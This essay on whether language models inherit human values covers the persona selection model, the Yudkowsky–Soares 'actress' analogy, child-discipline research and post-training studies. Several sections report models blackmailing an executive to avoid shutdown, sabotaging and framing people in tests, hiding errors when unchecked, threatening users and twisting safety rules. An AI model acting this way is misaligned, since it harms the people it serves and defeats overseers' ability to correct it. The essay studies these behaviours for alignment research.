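If post-training selects among learned patterns, it matters how those patterns are grouped. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that they are grouped into whole characters. The three work at Anthropic and credit the idea to several earlier writers. In their account, a model learns to simulate many personas during pretraining, since it can't predict a story without tracking what the people in it want. They gave one base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. Post-training, they say, then refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and chatbot users mostly deal with that character.

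Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, so this process can be formalized with Bayes' rule, much like the mixture of writers described earlier. The difference is that post-training changes the mixture weights lastingly, while a prompt changes them for one conversation.

Suppose pretraining leaves only two candidates for the Assistant's character, an honest professional with a probability of 60% and a flatterer with a probability of 40%. A training example shows the Assistant admitting an error. The professional would do this 80% of the time and the flatterer 20%, so each such example multiplies the odds in favour of the professional by four. The odds start at 1.5 to 1, rise to 6 to 1 after one example, and reach 24 to 1 after two, which is a probability of 96%.

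Those two examples also make the Assistant less likely to praise a bad poem, even though neither is about poetry, because the flatterer would praise it. This spread from one trait to another may be the best support for the inheritance argument. Adults who admit mistakes tend to keep promises too, partly because they learned both in the same years from the same people, and their writing reflects the connection. A developer who rewards one trait can therefore get others that no training example covered.

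Selection alone can't make the Assistant behave better than the best character available. In the same example, even with all the weight on the honest professional, the Assistant would admit only 80% of its errors. To raise that rate, post-training has to change the character as well as choose it, and Marks and colleagues accept that it does.

Selection also can't separate characters who behave alike in training. A careerist, for example, admits errors when somebody is likely to check and hides them otherwise. Suppose the professional starts at 50%, the flatterer at 40% and the careerist at 10%, and somebody always checks in training, so the careerist also admits errors with a probability of 0.8. After two examples, the professional is at 80%, the careerist at 16% and the flatterer at 4%. The professional is still five times as likely as the careerist. Byrnes makes the same point about training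 on ratings, which removes rude and incoherent behaviour but can't separate lasting niceness from niceness that ends when an opportunity arises. The ratio between those two has to come from the corpus. Byrnes thinks it is favourable, because people who are nice in internet text rarely turn out to be callous schemers. If so, pretraining favours lasting niceness in a way that training on ratings could not.

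### Evidence for the persona selection model

Some of the evidence comes from how assistants talk. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers seem to have had no reason to reward this, and Marks and colleagues think it happens because so many of the characters the model learned from are human. Other habits come from stories about machines. When someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

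Descriptions of a behaviour can also lead a model to adopt it. In an experiment the post cites, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told that it was Pangolin, the model answered in German, although this training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Learning a behaviour from descriptions alone goes beyond the mechanism Byrnes describes. The result also fits the finding by Tice and colleagues that documents about well-behaved AIs improve a model's choices.

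Narrow training can also shift a model's whole character. One model that had learned to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states. A commenter on the forum copy of *the persona selection model* objected that an equally plausible story could have been told if such experiments had come out the other way. The commenter's main example was a model that became malicious after learning to write insecure code. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so a model that stayed well-meaning would have seemed to fit too. Marks replied that the code in question looked too blatant to be careless, and that nobody could have predicted a modern speaker from the bird names. The commenter largely conceded the point about the birds. The objection still has some force, because an account gains less support from results it explains afterwards than from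 results it predicts, and most of the behavioural evidence is of the first kind.

Stronger evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature, or narrow pattern of activity, in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active both when the assistant faces an ethical dilemma and when the model reads about a character who faces one. A feature in Claude Opus 4.5 is active when the assistant withholds something it knows and in stories about people who hide their thoughts. When researchers strengthen features for secrecy or sycophancy, the assistant becomes secretive or sycophantic. These results suggest that the assistant's secrecy draws on the model's concept of human secrecy, although training could have produced a kind unrelated to it.

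Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. When the researchers pushed a model away from the assistant along this direction, it appeared to stop identifying itself as an AI.

Researchers outside Anthropic found something similar in 17 copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model, saved at different points in pretraining (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*). Much as Yu and colleagues did for moral categories, they found a direction for each trait by comparing the model's activity as it continued passages about a character who shows the trait and about one who doesn't. Usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, and even early ones could steer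 the finished assistant towards the trait. The early directions were rough, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the final ones, and the direction for humour had barely emerged by the end. The main results also held in a second model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that base models encode emotion as well as post-trained models do.

These experiments show that post-training leaves much of the older machinery in place and that this machinery can still control the assistant, but not that an assistant's ordinary good behaviour depends on it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour, so the evidence is more about vices than values. Marks and colleagues add that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are.

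### What might lie outside the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme is a popular image of the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster in a friendly mask, which has its own aims and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims of its own.

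An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny having any information about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice, who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might play Alice on every other subject and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever a user mentions those games. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the results and Alice is never asked, but the user is still misled. If this can happen, the system as a whole could be dishonest even if every character the model inherits is honest.

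Outside the format of a conversation, a post-trained model mostly behaves like a base model. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 didn't write a poem and continued the text as though it were part of a programmer's notebook file. This counts against the idea that the model has goals apart from the Assistant's, because one might expect some sign of them outside conversation.

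Another observation counts against the pure operating system view. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the assistant will work out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice (heads) or plan to poison a city's water (tails). They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the task the assistant prefers, while its base model typically stayed near even odds. Evidently, the assistant's preferences also influenced what the model wrote as the user.

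Post-training also creates some features that the base model lacks, though in one comparison these were under 1% of the total. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on, since programs have learned superhuman chess and Go without seeing a human game. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more post-training could make the character a poorer guide to the model's behaviour. Their impression was that no such decline occurred during 2025, when developers expanded post-training substantially, but they did not measure it.

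### The actress in the bar

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that people who say models inherit human character are confusing a performance with the performer. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare a model to an excellent actress who studies the drunks in one bar until she can predict what each of them will say. She can't rely on a stereotype, because she has to predict each drunk as an individual, just as a model has to predict the next word of a particular writer. Neither learning to do this nor acting out one of her predictions on request makes her drunk.

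Suppose somebody keeps adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, as training adjusts a model. An adjustment that made her drunk would muddle her thinking. She might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol and predict worse, so whoever was adjusting her brain would learn not to make her drunk. Similarly, a model that has to predict many people's accounts of taking psychedelic drugs would do worse if its own processing became disordered, because it might start to expect Chinese from someone writing in English. Training a model to predict people therefore discourages it from sharing their states.

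People can predict each other by sharing their states. To guess what Alice will do when she is angry, you can let yourself feel a little of her anger. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works because people have the same kind of brain and can use their own as a template for someone else's. A model starts with nothing like a human brain and has to learn a great variety of human minds from scratch. It also has to keep several possibilities open at once, such as that the next line will express fury or hurt. They think that becoming angry is unlikely to be an efficient way for a model to make these predictions.

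They conclude that the machinery for predicting many people differs from the machinery for being one of them. They argue that current training shouldn't be expected to produce a state resembling a human one by default, though they don't claim that no machine could ever have one. They write that "It wouldn't be real" even if a model trained on nothing but humanity's kindest words moved people to tears.

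### How well the replies work

In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir, debate this analogy. Simplicia asks why the argument wouldn't also show that a network can predict the answers to clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2, without doing clock arithmetic. Researchers who examined small networks trained on such sums found that they do compute the answers, by arranging the numbers in a circle. Doomimir replies that there is nothing to clock arithmetic except knowing how to do it, whereas someone can know everything about nice people without being nice. He seems right. The example supports the second premise, that models acquire moral concepts, but does not affect the third.

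Simplicia then argues that safety requires only nice behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the actress is drunk as long as she stays in character. Doomimir responds with the example of a con man who borrows five dollars and repays it, hoping to borrow much more later. But an actress and a con man both have purposes before they start performing. Simplicia points out that a language model has no earlier self that consults a model of nice people and then decides what to do: "The model is the model." Byrnes objects on the same grounds. He thinks Yudkowsky is picturing human prediction, in which a person expects something and separately decides how to act on it. A pretrained model doesn't make that separate decision, so there is no point at which an actress could step out of her role.

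*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that people are predictors too at the level where AIs are, because brains constantly predict what their senses will deliver next. People still have values, so being a predictor is no reason to doubt that models have them, though this is not evidence that they do.

The coin flip suggests that preferences interfere with prediction even if, like kindness, they don't impair thinking in general. Drunkenness may therefore be a fairer example than it seems. On a fair coin, a model that gives heads and tails equal odds has an average loss of 1 bit, while one that gives heads 88% and tails 1% averages about 3.4 bits. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had gone back to pretraining, the algorithm would have gradually removed that preference. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore probably right about base models, because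 training for prediction penalises any preference that makes the predictions less accurate.

Their argument doesn't carry over to post-training, the stage where the assistant takes shape. Post-training rewards the assistant for giving good replies, rather than scoring it mainly on how well it predicts other people's. A preference that would have been a handicap in prediction can therefore survive and spread, as this one apparently did. Because the analogy fails here, premise 3 looks more plausible for assistants than for base models.

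The shared features don't settle whether a separate performer is playing the character. An actress also uses what she knows about drunks when she plays one, so Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that the assistant and the characters in stories are built from the same features. Their critics have shown how to explain current models' conduct without a separate performer, and nobody has found one. That doesn't prove there is none, and it is little evidence about later systems. Davis's Doomimir expects more powerful AIs to search for ways of reaching goals, and he sees no reason why the part that models a nice person should end up choosing the goals. He compares that outcome to your beliefs about what your boss wants taking over your brain.

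### How human-like safe motives need to be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in late 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic. He thinks it plausible that AIs will have strange motives, but he questions how strange they will be and doubts that they make disaster certain. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. But early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them want it directly, whereas a language model has concepts of honesty and harm before post-training begins. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks having the concept so early makes the system more likely to develop motives based on it.

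He also complains that pessimists overlook evidence that alignment is easier than they had thought. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users in 2023, many people took this as a sign that alignment is hard, but few changed their minds when such episodes proved rare afterwards. Carlsmith notes that when current models deceive people or resist being shut down, they mostly do so for reasons a human can follow, such as finishing a task. He knew of no worrying case in which a model had gone rogue to pursue a goal that no human would recognise.

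Carlsmith's main argument concerns how human-like an AI must be to be safe. If an AI ran the world and pursued its goals as hard as possible, small flaws in those goals might ruin everything. He thinks developers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, deceive its users or resist correction. Such an AI needs motives for rejecting certain actions, but it doesn't need to share people's hopes for the distant future. He compares it with image-recognition software. Changes to a picture that a person would barely notice can fool the software, so it evidently doesn't see as people do, yet it is reliable enough for many uses, including on pictures unlike those it learned from.

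This makes the dispute about the actress less urgent, since a system could be safe whether or not its kindness is "real". But it doesn't support the inheritance argument, because an AI that refuses to deceive people for a reason no person has ever had would meet Carlsmith's standard without inheriting anyone's values. He also concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, and that an AI with long-term goals may find a way around its prohibitions. Relying on such motives in systems smarter than people seems to him "extremely dangerous". Human-like values would be useful partly because people have so much practice predicting each other.

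Even a thoroughly human character might not stay human as it became more capable. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument and gives the example of a robot that wants to make coffee when a baby is in the way. A friendly character guiding the robot is unlikely to think of kicking the baby aside, and will reject the idea if it does. But the corpus contains no real example of a kind superintelligence, so training has to extend the character beyond anything people have written about. The post argues that long training on programming and mathematics won't develop the character the way reflection and experience would develop a person. On this view, a model can inherit adults' current values without inheriting how they would revise them.

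A commenter replied that people have no example of a kind superintelligence to follow, so anyone who found a way to make humans much smarter would face the same difficulty. The post also assumes that a slight departure from human values would be fatal, which Carlsmith rejects for AIs that only have to follow instructions safely. The post's point about growth doesn't depend on this assumption. An assistant may start with the judgment of a sensible adult. But a sensible adult who met a wholly new kind of problem could change her mind about what mattered, and selecting a character from existing text doesn't ensure that the assistant would change its mind in a similar way.

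## Whether later training supplies the feedback that text lacks

A four-year-old girl grabs the toy truck her brother is playing with, and he cries. Their father tells her to look at her brother's face and give the truck back. The next day she asks for it first, or grabs it again and goes through the same thing. The feedback objection to the inheritance argument is that a model in pretraining never goes through anything like this. An algorithm corrects the model billions of times, but only on its guesses about what other people wrote.

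Suppose the corpus contains a story about this family, and the model predicts that the girl will hit her brother, but in the story she apologises. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to predict an apology in similar stories. The wrong prediction hurts nobody, and the story continues from the apology whatever the model predicted, so the model never has to deal with a situation its own mistake created.

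After learning from text, a model goes through post-training, in which it gives its own answers and an algorithm adjusts it according to how good they were. Whether this supplies the feedback that text lacks depends on how correction affects a child and how post-training affects a model.

### What correction does for a child

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman studied parental discipline from the 1960s onwards. In *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000), he calls an episode like the one with the truck a discipline encounter. A parent tries to change what a child is doing against the child's will, and keeps trying until the child complies, the parent gives up or something interrupts them. Among the preschoolers Hoffman observed, an average encounter took two or three attempts, though one took 17, and the children complied in over 80% of encounters. Hoffman thought these encounters mattered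 partly because they are so frequent.

The father could respond to the incident with the truck in at least three ways, which Maggi, Zaccaria and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood*. In power assertion, he smacks the girl or takes away a privilege. In love withdrawal, he is cold to her until she behaves. In induction, he reasons with her and points out what she has done to her brother.

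Hoffman thought induction worked best because it draws on a feeling the child already has. Another child's crying upsets her, and when her father explains that she caused it, her distress turns into guilt. After many such encounters she has what *Empathy and Moral Development* calls an emotionally charged script, in which hurting somebody leads to feeling bad about it. Eventually the script works without the explanations, so she leaves the truck alone even when her father is out of the room.

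There is some evidence that force works less well. In a 2003 study that Maggi and colleagues review, Kochanska observed mothers and their children from when the children were 14 months old until they were 73 months old. Children whose mothers had used more force when forbidding things behaved less well of their own accord in their fifth and sixth years. Force in the early years also explained 15% of the variation in antisocial conduct at 73 months, beyond what the study's other measures explained.

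These are correlations, and difficult children may provoke more force. Hoffman had already replied to this objection in *Moral internalization, parental power, and the nature of parent-child interaction* (1975), arguing that parents constrain children far more than children constrain parents. That makes it plausible that the parents' methods come first, but doesn't prove it. More awkwardly, *Disciplining young children*, a review of studies that tested explanations directly, concludes that in most circumstances explanations do not change young children's problem behaviour.

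Both claims could be true. An explanation might do little to stop the girl from grabbing today but still affect how she behaves at six. Parents also seldom rely on explanation alone. The mothers Dahl observed gave commands and stepped in physically when a child hurt somebody. If Hoffman is right, a reason helps when the child hears it just after acting, while she can still see the effect.

### How post-training corrects a model

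Post-training usually has three steps.

1. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts with good answers, and the algorithm makes those answers more likely, word by word. This is the same task as in pretraining, except that the text is now mostly conversation and only the assistant's part counts.
2. People or other models then compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score, r. The scores have to fit the comparisons, so that the probability of somebody preferring answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of two points means 88%.
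3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model close to where it started.

Some developers use direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model from the pairs themselves.

Only the third step clearly gives the model feedback on what it did. In the first step, the model still learns from answers somebody else wrote, much as if the father had read the girl a story about a child who asks nicely.

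Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that the third step aims for:

new P(answer) = old P(answer) × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a user wants help reading a partner's private messages, and the model either helps or suggests talking to the partner. If β is 1 and the suggestion scores three points higher than helping, training multiplies the odds of the suggestion by about 20. A model that made the suggestion 10% of the time before training will make it 69% of the time afterward, while one that started at 0.1% will reach only 2%.

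This kind of feedback therefore selects among things the model already does, because it can't reward an answer the model never produces. But developers can repeat the process on the resulting model. The suggestion that rose from 0.1% to 2% would reach 29% after a second round and 89% after a third. By then, a tendency that was barely detectable in the base model would be normal behavior for the trained one, and whether training selected an inherited value or formed a new one is partly a matter of definition.

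A score also comes without a reason. Turing had complained that reward and punishment convey too little information, and in Hoffman's terms a bare score is closer to power assertion than to induction. The comparison is loose, since nobody knows whether a model has anything like the distress that induction draws on. But it suggests the experiment of training one copy of a model on good conduct alone and another on good conduct with reasons.

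### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has run something close to this experiment. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests. In one test, an AI reads in a company's email that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of its own models.

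The researchers started with plain examples of good conduct. They had Claude invent scenarios that each gave an AI a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not use the unethical method. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody for a crime. That is a small improvement given how closely the training scenarios resembled the tests.

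For the next version, the researchers told the AI in the scenarios to think carefully about its role, to be open about its doubts and to leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so the model saw only the answers. The AI behaved well in both sets of answers, but explained its reasons more fully in the second. In one answer, an AI finds that its performance figures unfairly make it look bad. It notes that changing them would be falsifying records and decides to raise the problem through the proper channels. Training on the second set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

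In a third set, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. For example, a security engineer for a power grid wants automated defences to cut off more of the network without waiting for human approval. Claude won't name a new limit, and suggests first finding out why an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers in 2019.

| What Claude Sonnet 4 learned from | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct in tests |
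|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Good conduct in cases like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More cases with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about cases like the tests, although the AI giving the advice was never in danger of being shut down and had no tools to misuse. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader assessment of misconduct, where training on cases like the tests helped less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

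The quality of the reasons mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When the researchers left out this step, misconduct was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. Rewriting may have improved more than the reasons, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate their effect. Still, both versions gave advice on the same dilemmas, and the first drafts already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution.

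### Falling back on stories

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded such conduct by mistake, the conduct might have been a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap where the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. They now think the third explanation is mainly right. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its safety examples were ordinary conversations without tools. A mailbox that reveals an affair and a planned shutdown looks more like the opening of a thriller. On their account, the model continued the thriller, in which an AI that learned of the affair would probably use it for blackmail.

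Several results fit this diagnosis. In a test where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI another name, as if its safety training were tied to the Claude character. But it also misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so playing another character can't be the whole explanation. Further safety training reduced the misconduct even in a model without special preparation, which would be surprising if that training had been rewarding misconduct.

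If stories caused the problem, better stories should help. The researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, written to look like blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on fiction about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or taking criticism calmly in an ordinary difficult conversation, and describing its thoughts as it did so. The stories were not about blackmail. After the same general conversation training, models trained without these documents and stories blackmailed 65% of the time, compared with 19% for models trained on a large amount of them.

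This is good evidence that text can change a model's behavior without feedback on that behavior. It is weaker evidence for the inheritance argument, which is about text that adults wrote for their own purposes. The original corpus must have contained a huge amount of writing on why blackmail is wrong, and models trained on it still blackmailed. The text that helped came from a developer who had seen the model fail and knew what to correct. The process did involve acting, correction and trying again, but Anthropic's staff noticed and corrected the failures, and the next attempt often came from a different model.

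Feedback on the model's own answers also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a smaller model, three of which had learned from the constitutional documents, and trained all four with reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. The three kept their lead over the fourth. In a separate experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to their training conversations. Misconduct in the tests then fell somewhat faster, even though the tools were no use for the tasks.

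They also report similar effects when the same scenarios were used in reinforcement learning, with rewards for good conduct. If so, the content of the training mattered more than whether it came as examples or rewards. This goes against the strongest version of the feedback objection, which holds that only correction of one's own acts can produce a value that guides action.

One result suggests that the values had not fully become the model's own. Its answers fitted the constitution better when researchers asked "what does Claude think?" than when they asked "what do you think?" The gap remained after training on examples of good answers, and even in Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a child may be able to say what her family believes but hesitate over what she believes herself, though the model's gap may have quite different causes.

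### Whether the reasons do the work

A much simpler experiment casts some doubt on the importance of reasons. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model to box its final answers to mathematics questions, then asked it about other things, such as gifts. With examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to these other questions. When every training answer also began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%.

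But a sentence that had nothing to do with boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised it to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. With other filler sentences it was lower, in some cases only 21.5%. So part of the apparent effect of a reason may come from adding almost any sentence to the examples. A statement of habit is also a weak reason, since it doesn't explain what boxes are good for.

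Their test on animal welfare is closer to a moral case. Some training answers gave concern for animals as the reason for a recommendation, while others made the same recommendation for practical reasons. Models trained on the first kind showed more concern for animals in new conversations. This may be because the content of a reason matters, but it may also be because the second kind contained less concern for animals to copy.

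*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what reasons can add to examples. Li and colleagues first trained two copies of a base model on documents that explained an assistant's taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these tastes to a preference for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on identical examples of the tastes. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

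Good conduct is ambiguous in the same way. The girl who gives back the truck may learn that she shouldn't upset her brother, or that she shouldn't grab things while her father is watching. Induction is supposed to determine which lesson she learns, and the documents did this for the models.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on tests like the one with Kyle. They used documents that explain why an AI need not fear being shut down, followed by example conversations. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the documents, example conversations that included the AI's reasoning reduced misconduct to 48% and 14%. But when the researchers increased the examples to 80,000, the second model did about as well without the documents.

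The study also compared explaining a set of rules with adding more detailed rules. Both helped. After training on bare rules, one model twisted its own safety rules to justify harmful acts in 20% of cases. More detailed rules cut this to 12%, and explanations cut it to 2%. Explaining a rule's purpose apparently makes a model less likely to use the rule as an excuse. Three of the study's researchers also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, so the two results are not independent.

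The main evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI, which trained models on documents about good and bad AIs and found little lasting effect on realistic tasks. The documents also gave the AI's reasons, so reasons in text are not always enough. The reinforcement learning that followed affected the models' conduct more than the documents did, and improved it on all but one of the conversational tests, although it contained no safety training.

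The two companies' results may differ because they used different documents. Anthropic's documents described a particular character, Claude, which the model was later trained to play. OpenAI's were about assorted fictional AIs, and nothing in the later training identified the model as one of them. If this explains the difference, reading about good conduct helps most when training also gives the model a reason to apply what it reads to itself.

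### Judges that learned from the same text

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to select better examples of conduct using the reward model from Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but this worked even worse than the plain examples. They think the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognizing good conduct in such cases. Most models get their feedback largely from another model, so that model's flaws limit how good the feedback can be.

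Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, and Christian and colleagues tested whether the reward model keeps values from the language model's pretraining. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer. One developer had used the same preference data to train two reward models, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama model favored versions of "Freedom".

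The pattern held across ten reward models and 54 versions of the question. Models built on Llama scored words about achievement and independence higher than models built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The difference was moderate. Even the ten words that the Llama models scored highest included more about relationships than about achievement.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In further experiments, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together. That wasn't enough for reward models built on Qwen, and a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons in a pair of models that other researchers had trained by a different method. The base models' predictions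 showed the same leanings, so the leanings evidently came from pretraining.

In the formula for reinforcement learning, the old probabilities carry a base model's leaning into the result. If the reward model has the same leaning, the rewards add it again, and training meant to correct the inherited leaning partly reinforces it. Parents also have inherited values, often from the same culture as their children, but they can notice that a child's brother is crying, whereas a reward model has only the text of an answer.

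Preferring the word "freedom" to the word "love" is very different from judging whether to blackmail someone, and preferring either word is not a fault. But the study shows that models given the same feedback can end up with different values because they started from different text. This supports the claim that pretraining passes on values, and makes it harder to treat feedback as an independent check on them.

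### When post-training changes a model's opinions

The effects of post-training on a model's opinions about public questions depend at least as much on the post-training text as on the base model. One might expect the base model to matter more if post-training only selected among inherited values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen base models through post-training and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

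The models' opinions changed most during supervised fine-tuning, and very early in it. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI chatbot, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. The same base model became more supportive of immigration when it was trained on Alpaca, a set of invented instructions and answers. Although both collections are meant to teach models to follow instructions, about 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

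Later training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changed opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the answers in each pair, which differ mostly in style and seldom in the opinion they express. They describe the changes as minimal, but some were larger. On climate change, for example, support rose by 20 percentage points under one method and 27 under another.

In one experiment on preference training, researchers made pairs of answers in which one supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were marked as better, direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points. A standard form of reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, hardly changed it. Opinions moved more when the researchers weakened the penalty. So feedback can change what a model says it values,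 provided that the feedback is about values and the developers allow the model to move away from its starting point.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions more exactly. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly give different answers. They trained base models on eleven mixtures of these answers, ranging from 0% to 100% from the first group. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance. For example, a model whose training text gave one group's answer 70% of the time would side with that group more than 70% of the time. Models that reasoned before answering stayed much closer to the mixture.

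The researchers also tried to undo a model's existing preference. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture made a partisan model neutral, however partisan it had been. With DPO, an even mixture left the preference almost unchanged, and removing a strong one took a clear majority of opposing answers. Some models that went through reinforcement learning did not become neutral with any mixture.

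What a model learned first also affected how easily its answers could be changed. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore their earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Models that had started neutral and become Democratic changed 39% of the answers tested, compared with 14% for those that had leaned Democratic from the first stage. That first stage was supervised fine-tuning on survey answers, long after pretraining, so the result only loosely resembles the lasting effect of an early upbringing.

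These studies measure opinions on contested questions, where mature adults disagree. It may be much easier to change a model's view of immigration than to make it think cruelty is fine. Neither study measures how much pretraining contributed, and Bhatia and colleagues leave that question to future work. Still, a base model that can become neutral or partisan after a little fine-tuning has inherited the ability to express any opinion on these subjects rather than settled opinions of its own.

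The same appears to be true of some kinds of conduct. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) compares two Gemini models given only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning with the versions that Google released. They behaved very similarly on most tests, including tests of cheating, unsafe answers and moral dilemmas. For these models at least, reinforcement learning added little to the traits the company measured. Google DeepMind does not extend the finding to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

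This would weaken the reply that post-training supplies the feedback a childhood would have given, because supervised fine-tuning is the part of post-training that doesn't correct the model's own answers. However, other models often write the example answers, and those models may have been through reinforcement learning. The effects of feedback on one model could then reach the next through text, roughly as the inheritance argument says the effects of feedback on adults reach models.

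Liu and colleagues found that this can happen even when the text doesn't mention the values in question. They had partisan models answer questions from ordinary tests, including one of school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller model leaned towards the opinions of the model that taught it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports a similar problem with what it calls hereditary traits, which include blackmail in a test like the one with Kyle. Removing the examples that showed an unwanted trait often didn't remove the trait. Developers who want a model to inherit only the better part of what its predecessors learned may therefore be unable to do so by deleting the passages where the worse part is visible.

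## Whether values learned with nothing at stake guide action

Post-training gives a model feedback on its answers, but the model loses nothing when it answers badly, whereas people can suffer for their choices. Suppose a builder finds that the concrete he poured last week is too weak. Digging it up will cost him £4,000, and if he covers it over, he may lie awake whenever it rains. An assistant faces neither consequence, whether it advises him to dig up the concrete or helps him hide it.

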